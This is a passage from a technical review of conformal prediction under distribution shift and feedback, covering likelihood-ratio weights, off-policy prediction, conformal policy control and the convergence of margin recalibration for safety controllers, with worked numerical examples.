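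Randomising once per run avoids these problems. Suppose the engineer draws one of five margins with equal probability before each calibration run, and the controller is otherwise deterministic. Tibshirani and colleagues show that when a shift changes the distribution of a single variable, and everything else keeps its distribution given that variable, the weights depend only on that variable's likelihood ratio. For a new controller that always uses the third margin, calibration runs with that margin have weight 5 and the rest have weight 0. About 200 of 1,000 runs therefore have nonzero weight, regardless of their length, and the weighted bound is the ordinary conformal bound from those 200. The method gives no bound for a controller that uses a margin outside the original five.

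### Weights on single states and inputs

The ratio can also compare single steps instead of whole runs. Mittal and Gupta (2026), in *Calibrated for Which Policy?*, do this for world models, which are learned models that predict what a robot will observe after an action. Each data point consists of a state s, an input u and the next state, and its weight is

w(s, u) = d_new(s)/d_cal(s) × π_new(u | s)/π_cal(u | s),

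where d is the state occupancy, the distribution of states in which the model has to make a prediction. This weight contains only one action ratio, so it does not grow into a product over the whole run.

This guarantee is weaker because it covers only a single step. For one state and input drawn from the new controller's distribution, the next state lies within the bound with probability at least 1 − α. Mittal and Gupta say that this does not extend to whole trajectories. An engineer who wants 90 per cent coverage over 50 steps could use a union bound, but would then need 99.8 per cent coverage at each step, which requires at least 499 calibration points even without a shift. The proof also assumes that the points are independent, but consecutive steps of one run are not. Unlike weights on whole runs, these weights do not correct for hot motors.

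The occupancy ratio is harder to obtain than the action ratio because it depends on the unknown dynamics. Mittal and Gupta estimate the whole weight from states and inputs recorded under both policies, without using the outcomes. In control, however, recording the states that a new controller visits normally requires running it, which also lets the engineer record the next states, so the engineer might as well calibrate on the new data. The new controller need not be run for a single step from a common set of starting states, because the occupancy ratio is then 1 and the action probabilities are enough to compute the weight.

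Their experiment used 192 recorded steps of a Franka robot arm and a fixed model. They drew calibration data that favoured small movements and test data that favoured large ones, where the model made larger errors. Under the strongest shift, with a target of 90 per cent, unweighted bounds covered 55.0 per cent of test steps, while bounds weighted by the exact likelihood ratio covered 91.0 per cent. The effective sample size fell from 500 to 73. The experiment tests the weighting in isolation, but it did not run a new controller, and resampling a fixed set of steps ensures that the calibration and test distributions overlap.

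### What estimated weights cost

An engineer who wrote both controllers knows the action probabilities. If a human driver produced the calibration data, the engineer has to estimate at least the denominator of the ratio. A common method is to train a classifier to tell old inputs X from new ones. If it assigns probability p̂ to "new", then p̂/(1 − p̂) is proportional to the estimated likelihood ratio. On the wing-section data, Tibshirani and colleagues reached 91.0 per cent coverage with two different classifiers.

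Lei and Candès (2020), in *Conformal Inference of Counterfactuals and Individual Treatment Effects*, worked out the price of errors in the weights. If the estimate ŵ comes from separate data and averages 1 over the calibration distribution, coverage is at least 1 − α − Δ, where

Δ = ½ E|ŵ − w|

and the average is over the calibration distribution. An average error of 0.1 in the weights therefore costs at most five percentage points of coverage.

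The weights ŵ are the exact likelihood ratio for a slightly different deployment distribution, so the full guarantee holds under that distribution. Δ is the total variation distance between that distribution and the true one, which is the largest difference in the probabilities they assign to any event. Coverage is an event, so its probability differs by at most Δ between the two distributions.

In the robot-arm experiment the distance was 0.9 per cent, which guarantees at least 89.1 per cent coverage, and the estimated weights achieved 90.9 per cent. Mittal and Gupta then capped the weights at five, a common way to stop a few points from dominating. This raised the effective sample size from 73 to 125, but it also increased the distance to 18.7 per cent and reduced coverage to 83.8 per cent. A larger effective sample size is therefore not evidence of better weights.

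They could compute these distances only because they had designed the shift themselves. Their alternative bound, which uses the classifier's prediction loss instead of the true ratio, guaranteed only 66.5 per cent coverage in the same experiment. Estimating the ratio becomes harder as the number of variables grows, and *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) identifies this as the main practical obstacle to using conformal methods under distribution shift.

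### Predicting the outcome of a policy that has not run

Researchers in medicine and online recommendation similarly want to know what a new policy would do before anyone tries it. Their methods also deal with the difficulty of predicting an outcome before the policy has chosen its actions.

Taufiq, Ton and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Off-Policy Prediction in Contextual Bandits*, treat the case of a single decision. The context x might describe a patient, and y is the outcome of the treatment. They weight each pair by

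w(x, y) = P_new(y | x) / P_cal(y | x),

in which the action has been averaged out. The weight of the new case depends on its unknown outcome, so they try many candidate values of y and keep those whose score is within the bound for that value. With exact weights, coverage is at least 1 − α. With estimated weights it can fall by Δ, as in the result of Lei and Candès. Taufiq and colleagues assume that the records contain everything that influenced both the choice of action and the outcome. They also mention that nobody had yet extended the calibration-conditional guarantee, which protects against an unlucky calibration set, to shifted distributions.

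*Conformal Off-policy Prediction* (Zhang, Shi and Luo, 2022) avoids estimating the distribution of outcomes. For each record, the method draws a second, artificial action with probabilities proportional to π_new/π_cal and keeps the record only if the two actions agree. The actions in the kept records then follow the new policy. Suppose the old policy chose two actions with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2, and the new one would choose each half the time. The artificial probabilities are then 0.2 and 0.8, so the kept records contain both actions equally often, each making up 0.16 of the original records. Records are kept more often in some contexts than in others, and a weight that depends only on the context x corrects for this.

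Likelihood-ratio weights give coverage of at least 1 − α for any sample size if the old policy's probabilities are known, but only in the limit of large samples if they are estimated. The old policy must also have taken every action with at least some minimum probability. Zhang and colleagues tested the method on a short-video company's randomised experiment on how a pop-up window changes the number of searches each user makes. They learned a pop-up policy from half of the data and evaluated it on the other half, so the policy did not depend on the calibration data. Four variants of the method covered between 89.6 and 91.0 per cent of outcomes, against a target of 90 per cent.

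The experiment involved one decision per user. With several decisions, the method keeps a record only if the actions match at every stage. In the two-action example, it keeps 32 per cent of records after one decision but only 0.3 per cent after five, or about seven out of 2,000. Zhang and colleagues simulated up to five stages and generally reached the target coverage, but they describe the method as inefficient for long horizons.

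*Conformal Off-Policy Evaluation in Markov Decision Processes* (Foffano, Russo and Proutiere, 2023) comes closest to the control setting, with runs of 20 and 40 steps. Its method predicts a run's total reward y from its starting state x. The weight w(x, y) is the average of the product of action ratios over all calibration-policy runs that start at x and earn y. Averaging evens out some of the extremes, so the mean square of these weights is never larger than that of the products. The same construction would work with the run's largest model error in place of its total reward, and would give a controller a bound on that error before the run starts.

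The average still has to be estimated from training runs, which is difficult when the runs are long. When the two policies differ, most of the products are close to zero and a few are very large, so a neural network trained on them tends to output zero everywhere. Foffano and colleagues therefore used a simple average for each combination of starting state and reward, which requires a finite number of both. They also derived how many training runs this takes in the worst case. Suppose there are ten possible actions, the old policy acts at random 40 per cent of the time and the new one 20 per cent, and both otherwise choose the same best action. For runs of 20 steps, their formula gives more than a million training runs per combination to estimate the weights to within 0.1.

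The conformal intervals did much better than this worst case in simulations of a warehouse ordering stock. At 20 steps, with a standard score, they kept 90 per cent coverage for every new policy tested, though they grew wide when the policies differed a lot. Importance weighting without a conformal correction lost coverage quickly as the policies became more different, especially at 40 steps.

### Control papers that choose the weights by hand

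Two control papers from 2026 use weighted conformal prediction, but their weights are not likelihood ratios. They rely on a theorem by Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability*, which allows any fixed weights. Coverage is then at least

1 − α − Σ w̃_i d_i,

where w̃_i is the normalised weight of calibration point i, and d_i is the total variation distance between the joint distribution of all the scores and the same distribution with score i and the new score swapped. Likelihood-ratio weights correct the shift. Fixed weights only limit the damage, by giving less influence to points that probably differ from the new one. The remaining loss is unknown unless the engineer assumes something about the distances d_i.

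D'Silva and Tsukamoto (2026), in *Statistical Contraction for Chance-Constrained Trajectory Optimization of Non-Gaussian Stochastic Systems*, consider a vehicle with known dynamics and unknown noise. They calibrate a learned tracking controller on random reference paths and then deploy it on an optimised path, which causes a distribution shift. Their theorem assumes a limit on the resulting loss of coverage, and they acknowledge that this limit cannot be known in advance. In both of their experiments they judged the shift small and weighted all points equally, so the experiments do not test likelihood-ratio weighting.

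The controller itself did well. In simulations of a car, with 200 runs for each of two kinds of noise, at most 1.5 per cent of runs violated the constraints at any one step, below the 10 per cent allowed. A real Crazyflie drone stayed within its bounds on all 15 flights, but a drone with a true failure rate of 10 per cent would also do so about one time in five.

Srinivasan, Leeman and Chou (2026) use unequal weights in *Safety Beyond the Training Data*. Their model predictive controller bounds the error of a learned model at each planned state and input, and a calibration point's weight shrinks exponentially with its distance from that state and input. To limit the loss of coverage, they assume that the distribution of the score changes gradually with this distance and that the calibration data are independent of the states visited. The first assumption is hard to reconcile with their deterministic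 dynamics, under which the error at a given state and input is a single number. If the errors at two points differ at all, the total variation distance between their distributions is 1, the maximum, however close together the points are.

In ten simulated drives through a region without training data, Srinivasan and colleagues' controller always succeeded, while one with a simpler error bound failed once and one with no error bound failed twice. With a simulated quadcopter, their controller succeeded in eight of ten runs, compared with four for the controller without an error bound. The coverage results were less favourable than these counts of safe runs. When the car first entered the region without training data, the model errors fell outside the predicted bounds, and they returned inside only as the controller added new measurements to its calibration data. Srinivasan and colleagues note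 that adding these measurements may violate the independence their theorem assumes.

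## What if the calibration data also chose the controller?

Ordinary likelihood-ratio weights do not apply to a controller that uses the conformal quantile as its margin, because this controller depends on the calibration data. Fannjiang and colleagues called this situation feedback covariate shift and extended the weights to it by giving each calibration point its own likelihood ratio.

### Weights that account for the choice

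As in the derivation of ordinary weights, suppose we do not know which of the n + 1 data points is new. If it is z_i, the other n points were the calibration data, and they determined the distribution that x_i came from. The weight of z_i is therefore proportional to

v(x_i; D_i) = p̃(x_i; D_i) / p(x_i),

where D_i contains every point except z_i, p is the input density under the calibration policy, and p̃(·; D_i) is the input density that the engineer's procedure would have produced from D_i. For a calibration point, D_i includes the actual new point, whose outcome is still unknown. The method therefore tries many candidate outcomes and keeps those whose score lies within the weighted quantile.

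Coverage is then at least 1 − α for any number of calibration points. The theorem requires exact densities, and overlap for every data set that could have arisen.

Suppose a robot brakes either gently or hard in each run, with equal probability under the calibration policy. The engineer deploys a bold controller, which brakes hard with probability 0.8, if no calibration score exceeds 9, and otherwise a cautious one, which brakes hard with probability 0.2. The nine calibration runs have scores 1, 2, …, 9, and the robot braked hard only in the runs that scored 8 and 9. The engineer therefore deploys the bold controller, and it brakes hard in the new run. Let α = 0.2.

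Under ordinary weights, each gentle run counts 0.4 and each hard run 1.6. The calibration runs add up to 6.0, and the new run adds 1.6, for a total of 7.6. The bound is infinite because 80 per cent of 7.6 is 6.08, slightly more than the calibration runs' 6.0.

The new weights give a finite bound of 9. If a new run with a candidate score above 9 had swapped places with a calibration run, the calibration data would have included this high score, and the engineer would have deployed the cautious controller. Each gentle calibration run therefore counts 1.6 and each hard one 0.4, for a total of 12.0, while the new run still counts 1.6. The combined weight is 13.6, and the running total reaches 80 per cent of it at score 7, so the method rules out every score above 9.

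Ignoring the dependence can also make the bound too small. If the engineer's rule is reversed and the new run brakes gently, ordinary weights give a bound of 7, but the new weights cannot rule out scores above 9.

Fannjiang and colleagues point out that the two kinds of weights nearly agree when replacing one data point barely changes the new input distribution. A conformal margin is fairly stable, because replacing one calibration score moves the k-th smallest score no further than the next score in rank. But even a tiny change in the margin may lead a deterministic controller to apply inputs that the old controller would never have applied.

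### Valid bounds for designed proteins

Fannjiang and colleagues tested their weights on a fluorescent protein with 13 variable positions and two options at each. Earlier experiments had measured the brightness of all 8,192 variants. In each trial they drew 96, 192 or 384 variants at random, fitted a regression model to them, and then drew a new variant with probability proportional to e^(λ × predicted brightness). A larger λ favors variants with higher predicted brightness more strongly.

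With a target of 90 per cent and 2,000 trials per setting, coverage never exceeded 92.4 per cent, so the intervals were not much more conservative than necessary. At the greediest settings with little data, however, many intervals covered the data set's entire range of brightness, so they were valid but useless. Ordinary weights, which have no guarantee here, often gave even wider intervals. The difference shrank with more data or a smaller λ.

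The method takes a lot of computation because each D_i contains the candidate outcome, so every candidate requires new models. With 96 data points and the 111 candidate values that Fannjiang and colleagues tried, this means 97 × 111 = 10,767 models for one new protein. They needed only 97 because they used a linear model, whose predictions change linearly with the candidate value, but this shortcut doesn't work for a neural network.

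Prinster, Saria and Liu (2023), in *JAWS-X*, reduced the computation needed for any kind of model. Their method leaves out one data point at a time, trains a model on the rest and uses its error on the point left out. The guaranteed coverage drops to 1 − 2α, so an engineer who wants 90 per cent has to set α to 0.05. A variant that trains only K models needs less computation and keeps the same guarantee, though its intervals are often wider or more variable.

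| Method | Guaranteed coverage | Models for 96 data points and one new point |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback weights with every candidate outcome | 1 − α | 10,767 (97 if the model is linear) |
| Leave-one-out models | 1 − 2α | 96 |
| Only K leave-one-out models | 1 − 2α | K |
| Separate training and calibration data | 1 − α | 1 |

### Why a separate calibration set stops helping

The last row of the table is the split conformal method with ordinary weights. If the engineer trains the model on one part of the data and designs the new input distribution from this model alone, the calibration data do not influence the design. Once the training data are fixed, the calibration data and the new point are independent, and the problem is ordinary covariate shift.

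Fannjiang and colleagues used this approach for the protein shells of a virus that carries genes into cells. They had more than 8.5 million measured sequences and used 10,000 of them for calibration in each of 500 trials. Coverage was very close to 90 per cent at every setting. At the greediest setting, the set was infinite for more than 17 per cent of the designed sequences because the design had moved too far from the calibration data.

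A control engineer can use the same split, training f̂ and designing a nominal controller on one part of the data and computing the quantile q on the calibration part. The guarantee applies to this controller, with or without a margin chosen from the training part, but no longer applies once the engineer uses q as the margin.

The engineer could use a third set of runs to calibrate the controller that has margin q, but this produces a new quantile q′. If q′ is at most q, the margin passes the test described earlier. If q′ is larger, using it as the margin changes the controller again, and the engineer has used up another data set.

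### Many rounds of feedback

An engineer who keeps improving a controller repeats this loop, and each round's data depend on all earlier rounds. *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* calls this multistep feedback covariate shift. The first n points are independent draws from one distribution. After that, the distribution of each new input may depend on everything observed so far, but the distribution of the outcome given the input stays the same.

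The paper's main theorem is more general and covers any joint distribution that has a density f. Given all n + 1 points without their order, the probability that z_i came last is

(sum of f over all orders that end with z_i) / (sum of f over all orders).

These probabilities are the weights, and the rest of the proof is the same as for ordinary weights. If the data are exchangeable, every ordering of the data has the same density, so each weight is n!/(n + 1)! = 1/(n + 1) and the method reduces to ordinary conformal prediction.

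Under the theorem, coverage no longer requires exchangeability, but an engineer has to know f and evaluate it for every order of the data points. Ten points have 3,628,800 orders, and 33 points have about 9 × 10³⁶. In the multistep setting, the outcome probabilities are the same for every order, so they cancel and leave only the input probabilities that the algorithm used. If the algorithm also ignores the order of its past data, the number of terms after t rounds falls to about (n + 1)(n + 2)…(n + t), which is still 52 million for n = 32 and t = 5.

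The paper therefore keeps only the factors from the d most recent rounds. With d = 2, the same example needs about 36 × 37 = 1,332 terms. The resulting weights are approximate, so the exact guarantee no longer applies, but a larger d brings them closer to the exact weights.

The first experiment used a linear model to design fluorescent proteins over five rounds, starting from 32 measured variants. Over 1,000 repetitions, the method's coverage with d = 2 stayed above the target in every round. Coverage fell below the target with unweighted conformal prediction, and also with the one-round weights of Fannjiang and colleagues in the second, third and fourth rounds.

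The second experiment used a neural network and ran for ten rounds. The approximation kept its coverage with d = 3 and d = 4, but some of the intervals were infinitely wide. In a third experiment, an algorithm chose which data points to have labelled over 70 rounds. The method with d = 3 again kept its coverage, but the others did not, including an online method that adjusts its failure rate after each hit or miss.

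The paper attributes the infinite intervals to overly aggressive design and shows that limiting how strongly the algorithm may favour particular inputs makes them finite again. It describes the underlying difficulty as a conflict between the change that control introduces and the consistency that statistics requires.

### Why one long run is not enough

Because the theorem allows any dependence between data points, an engineer who calibrates on the time steps of a single run gets a valid bound, but that bound is infinite. This is a derivation from the theorem, not a published result.

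If each time step is a data point (x_t, u_t, x_(t+1)), with the state and control as its input and the next state as its outcome, then each state in the middle of the run appears twice, once as the outcome of a step and once in the input of the following step. If a run goes from 0 to 0.4, then to 0.7 and then to 0.9, and someone shuffles the three steps, we can still tell that the step from 0.7 to 0.9 came last, because only one order has each step starting where the previous one ended. Every other order has zero density because it would require a jump that the system cannot make.

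The last step therefore has weight 1 and the others have weight 0. The method replaces the last score with infinity, so the bound is infinite for every α below 1, however long the run is. Random noise in the motion or in the controller does not change this, because the recorded states still show the order of the steps.

The approximation with d rounds does not help either, because it assumes that the next input does not depend on the order of past data. This assumption suits an algorithm that fits a model to all its data, but the next state of a physical system depends mainly on its current state.

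A system with finitely many states can revisit a state, and its steps may then be possible in more than one order. But unless the run ends in the state where it started, every possible order ends with a step into the same final state, so the method can compare the last step only with earlier steps into that state.

Whole runs with independently drawn starting states avoid the domino problem, since where a run starts doesn't depend on how the previous one ended. But if the controllers are deterministic, the bound is usually still infinite, as it is with ordinary weights.

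Drawing the margin at random from a short list before each run also solves this problem. The data can influence each margin's probability, as long as no probability is zero.

### Choosing a controller instead of describing one

All the weights so far give an error bound for a controller that already exists. Engineers usually want to start with an acceptable level of risk and find a controller that meets it. *Conformal Policy Control* calls the first use of conformal prediction descriptive and the second prescriptive, and notes that using the bounds to select a policy voids their guarantee.

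Choosing a controller by its calibration results favours lucky estimates. Suppose ten controllers each violate a constraint in 12 per cent of runs, and an engineer tests each on its own 100 runs and accepts an observed violation rate of up to 10 per cent. Each controller has about a one in three chance of passing, so the chance that at least one passes is about 98 per cent. The engineer would then deploy a controller that is too risky, even though each estimate was unbiased.

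**The cap on the likelihood ratio.** The paper's method starts from a safe policy π₀, whose expected loss is known to be at most α, and an optimised policy π_new that may be unsafe. The loss is any number between 0 and some limit B, for example 1 if a run violates a constraint and 0 if it does not. The method blends the two policies by capping the likelihood ratio at a number β:

π_β(u | x) is proportional to min{π_new(u | x), β π₀(u | x)}.

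Suppose a vehicle can drive at three speeds.

| | Slow | Medium | Fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe policy π₀ | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Optimised policy π_new | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| Smaller of π_new and 2π₀ | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Blended policy for β = 2 | 0.17 | 0.50 | 0.33 |

The third row sums to 0.6, and dividing it by this sum gives the fourth row. After the division, the blended policy drives fast 3.3 times as often as the safe policy, so the final ratio can exceed β. In this example, the blended policy is the same as the safe policy when β is 1/6 or less, and the same as the optimised policy when β is 6 or more.

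Rejection sampling draws actions from the blended policy without computing the sum. The vehicle draws a speed from the optimised policy, always accepts slow or medium, accepts fast one time in three, and draws again after a rejection. This saves no computation with three speeds, but it helps when a policy generates long sequences and has too many possible actions to sum over. For small β, drawing from the safe policy instead rejects fewer samples.

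**How the data determine the cap.** For each β, the method estimates the expected loss of π_β by weighting the past losses and assuming the maximum loss B for the new action. It starts with the smallest β and raises β until the estimate first exceeds α, then keeps the last value that passed. It stops there even if a larger β would pass, because expected loss may not always rise with β.

The chosen value β̂ depends on the data, and the guarantee takes this into account:

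expected loss ≤ α + max(α, B − α) × ε.

Here ε measures stability as the average relative change in β̂ when one data point replaces another. With losses of 0 or 1 and α = 0.1, a 5 per cent change raises the limit from 0.1 to 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.145. An engineer can estimate ε by recomputing β̂ with different points left out, but the theorem uses the true value, which is unknown.

The guarantee also assumes exact weights computed over all orderings of the data, but the paper's experiments do not use these weights. They treat all past policies as one mixture and estimate the largest possible weight from samples. Like the other methods in this section, this one requires every action possible under one policy to be possible under the others.

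The last condition rules out the usual safety controller. A more general version of the theorem allows control parameters other than β, provided that action probabilities change smoothly with the parameter. The margin r of a deterministic quadratic program does not meet this condition either.

In one experiment, an algorithm chose which records to add to its training data, and some choices violated an artificial constraint. With α = 0.2, the method kept the violation rate at the target on three data sets while the prediction error fell. In some cases the error was lower than without the constraint.

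A second experiment used a small language model to improve sequences of 32 symbols, an artificial stand-in for protein design. Without the cap, the share of invalid sequences quickly rose above 80 per cent. The method controlled this share, and when α was above 0.6, its search found slightly better sequences than the uncapped search. Limiting invalid sequences to 60 per cent saves laboratory effort, but that failure rate would be far too high for a drone.

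The third task was to find the highest point of a two-dimensional test function without leaving an unknown permitted region. With α = 0.4, the method stayed well below the limit at all three settings of the search algorithm, while the same algorithm without the cap exceeded it.

### A guarantee for the policy actually deployed

Like marginal coverage, a limit on expected loss holds only on average over data sets. A 10 per cent limit would allow one policy in ten to fail 55 per cent of the time if the other nine fail 5 per cent of the time. In *High Probability Risk Control for Online Policy Learning*, Guo, Prinster and colleagues (2026) aim for the stronger guarantee that the deployed policy's expected loss exceeds α with probability at most δ.

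The method estimates the expected loss of each policy in a finite list of candidates. Because a policy can look good by chance, the method also simulates the largest estimation error across the list. Each simulation multiplies every data point's contribution to the error by a random number from a normal distribution, using the same numbers for all candidates. A candidate is eligible if its estimated loss plus the 1 − δ quantile of these largest errors is at most α. If none is eligible, the method deploys a known safe policy.

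This guarantee holds only in the limit of many rounds, so it doesn't apply to the first few deployments, when engineers know least about a new controller. It also requires that every action keeps some minimum probability and that the sequence of policies converges.

Guo and colleagues also replace the sum over all orders with a faster calculation. They build a table with one row for each policy and one column for each data point, where each entry is the probability that the policy would have chosen that data point's action. They then apply the Sinkhorn algorithm, which repeatedly rescales the rows and columns until each adds up to 1. The last row contains the weights for the candidate policy.

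The first of two approximations is the rescaling, which makes the weights more even than the exact ones when there are few data points. With two points, if one order is four times as likely as the other, the exact weights are 0.8 and 0.2, but the rescaled ones are 0.67 and 0.33. Guo and colleagues report that the error was small in their tests.

The second approximation matters more for feedback. Computing the exact weights, as in the method of Fannjiang and colleagues, requires the policies the algorithm would have learned if the data had arrived in another order. That would mean retraining for every order, so Guo and colleagues keep the learned policies fixed and reorder only the data. Their weights therefore do not account for how different data would have changed the policies.

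They tested the method on breast cancer diagnosis, stock selection and a safety quiz for language models. On all three, it had the lowest risk of the methods compared, and the share of runs that met the limit was consistent with the chosen δ. For diagnosis, the limit was 4 per cent missed cancers, with δ = 0.1. The quiz used a fixed sequence of policies, so only the diagnosis and stock tasks involved feedback. They also tested the method on filtering false claims from medical answers, a task without feedback or any other shift.

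### No tests in closed-loop control

None of the papers that introduce these methods tests them on a physical or simulated control system. The evidence comes from protein and sequence design, choosing data to label, optimising test functions, diagnosis, stock selection and question answering. One of the data sets in *Conformal Policy Control* is called Robot Arm Kinematics, but the algorithm chooses training examples from a fixed table of records and does not control an arm.

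In these tasks, the algorithm's last action does not determine which situation it faces next. A protein designer can propose any sequence in the next round, and the next patient's condition does not depend on the previous diagnosis. A drone's next position, however, depends on its last thrust command. Guo and colleagues leave safe exploration in reinforcement learning, where actions affect later states, to future work.

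## What does recalibrating under the deployed controller guarantee?

Weighting old runs gives no usable bound when the new controller does things the old one never did. An engineer can avoid weights by running the new controller and measuring the errors in those runs. These runs and the next run under the same controller come from the same distribution, so ordinary conformal prediction applies. But putting the new bound into the controller can change its behavior, and later runs may then come from a different distribution.

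### One round of naive recalibration

Naive recalibration repeats three steps:

1. Run the controller with the current margin r_j from n independently drawn starting states, and compute the score of each run.
2. Compute the conformal quantile q_j of these scores.
3. Use q_j as the next margin, r_(j+1) = q_j, and start again.

The quantile q_j is a valid bound on the errors of the controller that produced the data. But that controller allows for errors only up to r_j, so the safety proof applies to it only if q_j ≤ r_j. The next controller allows for errors up to q_j, but its errors follow a different distribution, as Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues point out.

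If q_j ≤ r_j, the current controller has passed the margin test described earlier, and the engineer could keep that controller and its guarantee. Naive recalibration instead switches to the smaller margin q_j and loses the guarantee.

### The fixed point

Let Q(r) be the exact 90 per cent quantile of the scores that the controller with margin r produces. The margin covers at least 90 per cent of its own controller's scores if Q(r) ≤ r. The fixed point r* is the margin that satisfies r* = Q(r*), and a controller that uses it has exactly 90 per cent coverage if the scores have a continuous distribution. Recalibrating this controller with unlimited data would return the same margin, so the controller would stop changing.

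Three invented examples show how naive recalibration can approach r* or miss it. All three have r* = 2.

- Q(r) = 1 + 0.5r, starting from r = 0. Errors grow with the margin, for example because motors are less accurate when the controller drives them harder.
- Q(r) = 3 − 0.5r, starting from r = 4. Errors shrink as the margin grows, as with pedestrians who react less to a car that keeps its distance.
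- Q(r) = 5 − 1.5r, starting from r = 2.1. Errors shrink in the same way, but three times as fast.

To turn the margins into coverage, assume that the scores follow an exponential distribution with 90 per cent quantile Q(r).

| Round | Margin (coverage), Q = 1 + 0.5r | Margin (coverage), Q = 3 − 0.5r | Margin (coverage), Q = 5 − 1.5r |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 (0%) | 4 (over 99.9%) | 2.10 (92.7%) |
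| 1 | 1 (78.5%) | 1 (60.2%) | 1.85 (85.3%) |
| 2 | 1.5 (86.1%) | 2.5 (96.3%) | 2.23 (95.4%) |
| 3 | 1.75 (88.3%) | 1.75 (85.0%) | 1.66 (78.3%) |
| 4 | 1.875 (89.2%) | 2.125 (92.0%) | 2.51 (99.0%) |

With Q = 1 + 0.5r, the margin moves halfway to 2 in each round, so it converges but is always too small. Starting from 4 instead would give 3, 2.5, 2.25 and so on, all large enough. With Q = 3 − 0.5r, the margin alternates between values above and below 2, so every second controller undercovers.

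With Q = 5 − 1.5r, each change in the margin is 1.5 times as large as the last, unless the margin starts at exactly 2. Errors can't be negative, so Q can't fall below zero, and the margins end up alternating between 0 and 5. A margin of 3 would have passed the test from the start, since its quantile is only 0.5. In all three examples Q(r) − r falls as r grows, so every margin above 2 passes. Recalibration doesn't have to converge for an engineer to have a guarantee, and it can converge without providing one in any round.

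For some systems, no margin gives the required coverage under the controller that uses it. In the one-dimensional example where coverage fell to zero, the first deployed margin was 1.34, and the scores under it had a quantile of 2.73. Repeated recalibration gives margins of 2.73, then 6.6, then 17.9, because a larger margin requires a larger input and the error grows faster than the input.

Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues give a condition that rules out both kinds of divergence. Suppose that, from every starting state, changing the margin by one unit changes the score by at most κ. Then Q also changes by at most κ per unit of margin. If this loop gain κ is below 1, there is at most one fixed point. With exact quantiles, each round of naive recalibration then multiplies the distance to r* by at most κ.

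Real quantiles come from finite samples. If the sample quantile is off by η_j, then

|r_(j+1) − r*| ≤ κ |r_j − r*| + |η_j|,

so the margin keeps moving around r* and never settles. With exponential scores and 250 runs per round, the standard error of the quantile is about 8 per cent, or 0.16 at a margin of 2. Even a controller that sits exactly at r* will get a fresh quantile below r* about half the time, and the next margin will then be too small.

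The stricter rank used for calibration-conditional guarantees helps with this. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues treat the resulting increase in the estimated quantile as a bias that keeps the margin away from r*, but the bias is conservative. If it adds 0.1 to each quantile and Q = 1 + 0.5r, the margin settles around 2.2, above the true quantile of 2.1 at that margin.

### Binny and Dixit's convergence theorem

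Binny and Dixit prove convergence for whole distributions of trajectories. One round of their method is the map F∘CP introduced earlier, which leads from the current distribution to a threshold and from there to the next distribution. They measure the distance between distributions by the Wasserstein-1 distance W₁, the smallest average distance by which trajectories must move to turn one distribution into the other. The theorem has two assumptions:

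|CP(D₁) − CP(D₂)| ≤ L_CP W₁(D₁, D₂)

W₁(F(q₁), F(q₂)) ≤ L_MPC |q₁ − q₂|

L_CP bounds how far the threshold moves per unit change in the distribution, and L_MPC bounds how far the distribution moves per unit change in the threshold. One round of recalibration therefore multiplies the distance between any two distributions by at most L_CP × L_MPC. If this product is below 1, repeated rounds converge to a unique fixed point from any starting distribution, by Banach's fixed-point theorem.

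Recalibrating this way guarantees coverage only in the limit. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* also distinguishes convergence to a fixed-point distribution from coverage after each policy update. The stopping rule doesn't guarantee coverage after finitely many updates, because the algorithm stops when the new quantile is close to the current margin, either above or below it, and then returns an updated margin whose controller has not yet run. Keeping the current margin, and stopping only if the new quantile is no larger than it, would give a guarantee for the controller that produced the data.

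The algorithm also smooths its updates by setting the next margin to (1 − γ) times the old margin plus γ times the new quantile. If Q is a straight line with slope a, each round then multiplies the distance to r* by 1 − γ(1 − a) instead of a. For Q = 5 − 1.5r, the iteration converges for any γ below 0.8, and γ = 0.4 reaches r* = 2 in one step. Binny and Dixit use 0.8 and 0.9, which would be too little smoothing for this example to converge. Smoothing slows convergence when errors grow with the margin, and it can't make the iteration converge if the slope is 1 or more. It also leaves the margin below the measured quantile whenever the margin is rising.

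### How well the assumptions hold

The theorem adapts a framework from *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) for predictions that influence their own outcomes. For example, a bank that predicts a high risk of default charges more interest, which makes default more likely. A model is performatively stable if it is the best model for the data that its own use produces. Such a model corresponds to a margin at the fixed point, because retraining it on those data would not change it.

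Perdomo and colleagues show that repeated retraining converges to a stable model if the model's effect on the data is weak enough and the loss function is smooth and strongly convex (it curves upwards everywhere by at least some minimum amount). They also show that retraining can fail to converge if any one of these conditions is missing. In one of their counterexamples, the loss is linear and the model alternates between 1 and −1 forever, however weak its effect on the data.

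Their convergence theorem does not apply to recalibration because the loss that recalibration minimises is neither smooth nor strongly convex. A 90 per cent quantile is the value of r that minimises the average pinball loss, which is 0.9(s − r) if the score s is above r and 0.1(r − s) if it is below. The loss is two straight lines that meet in a kink. Binny and Dixit need the assumption about L_CP because they cannot use the theorem here.

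They argue that L_CP is at most 1 under mild conditions, citing *Conformal Prediction under Lévy-Prokhorov Distribution Shifts* (Aolaritei, Jordan and colleagues, 2025). That paper considers shifts in which every score may move by up to ε and a fraction ρ of the scores may move anywhere. The worst-case quantile at level β is then the old quantile at level β + ρ, plus ε. With ρ = 0, the quantile moves by at most ε, which gives a constant of 1. But ε limits the largest movement of any score, whereas W₁ measures the average movement.

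Suppose that 89 per cent of runs score 0 and 11 per cent score 1, so the 90 per cent quantile is 1. If the scores of 1 per cent of all runs drop from 1 to 0, the quantile falls to 0, although W₁ is only 0.01. The ratio of the quantile's change to W₁ grows without limit as the starting proportions approach 90 and 10, so no finite L_CP works for all distributions. The problem remains for smooth distributions, because a small rearrangement can still move the quantile by an amount proportional to the square root of W₁.

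A constant of 1 also requires that the score change by at most one unit per unit of movement in the trajectory. If the score can change k times as fast, Aolaritei and colleagues' limit on the quantile's movement grows from ε to kε. Binny and Dixit's score is the distance between the actual and predicted positions, and a neural network predicts the position from the earlier trajectory. If the network is sensitive to its input, the score could change by more than one unit per unit of movement.

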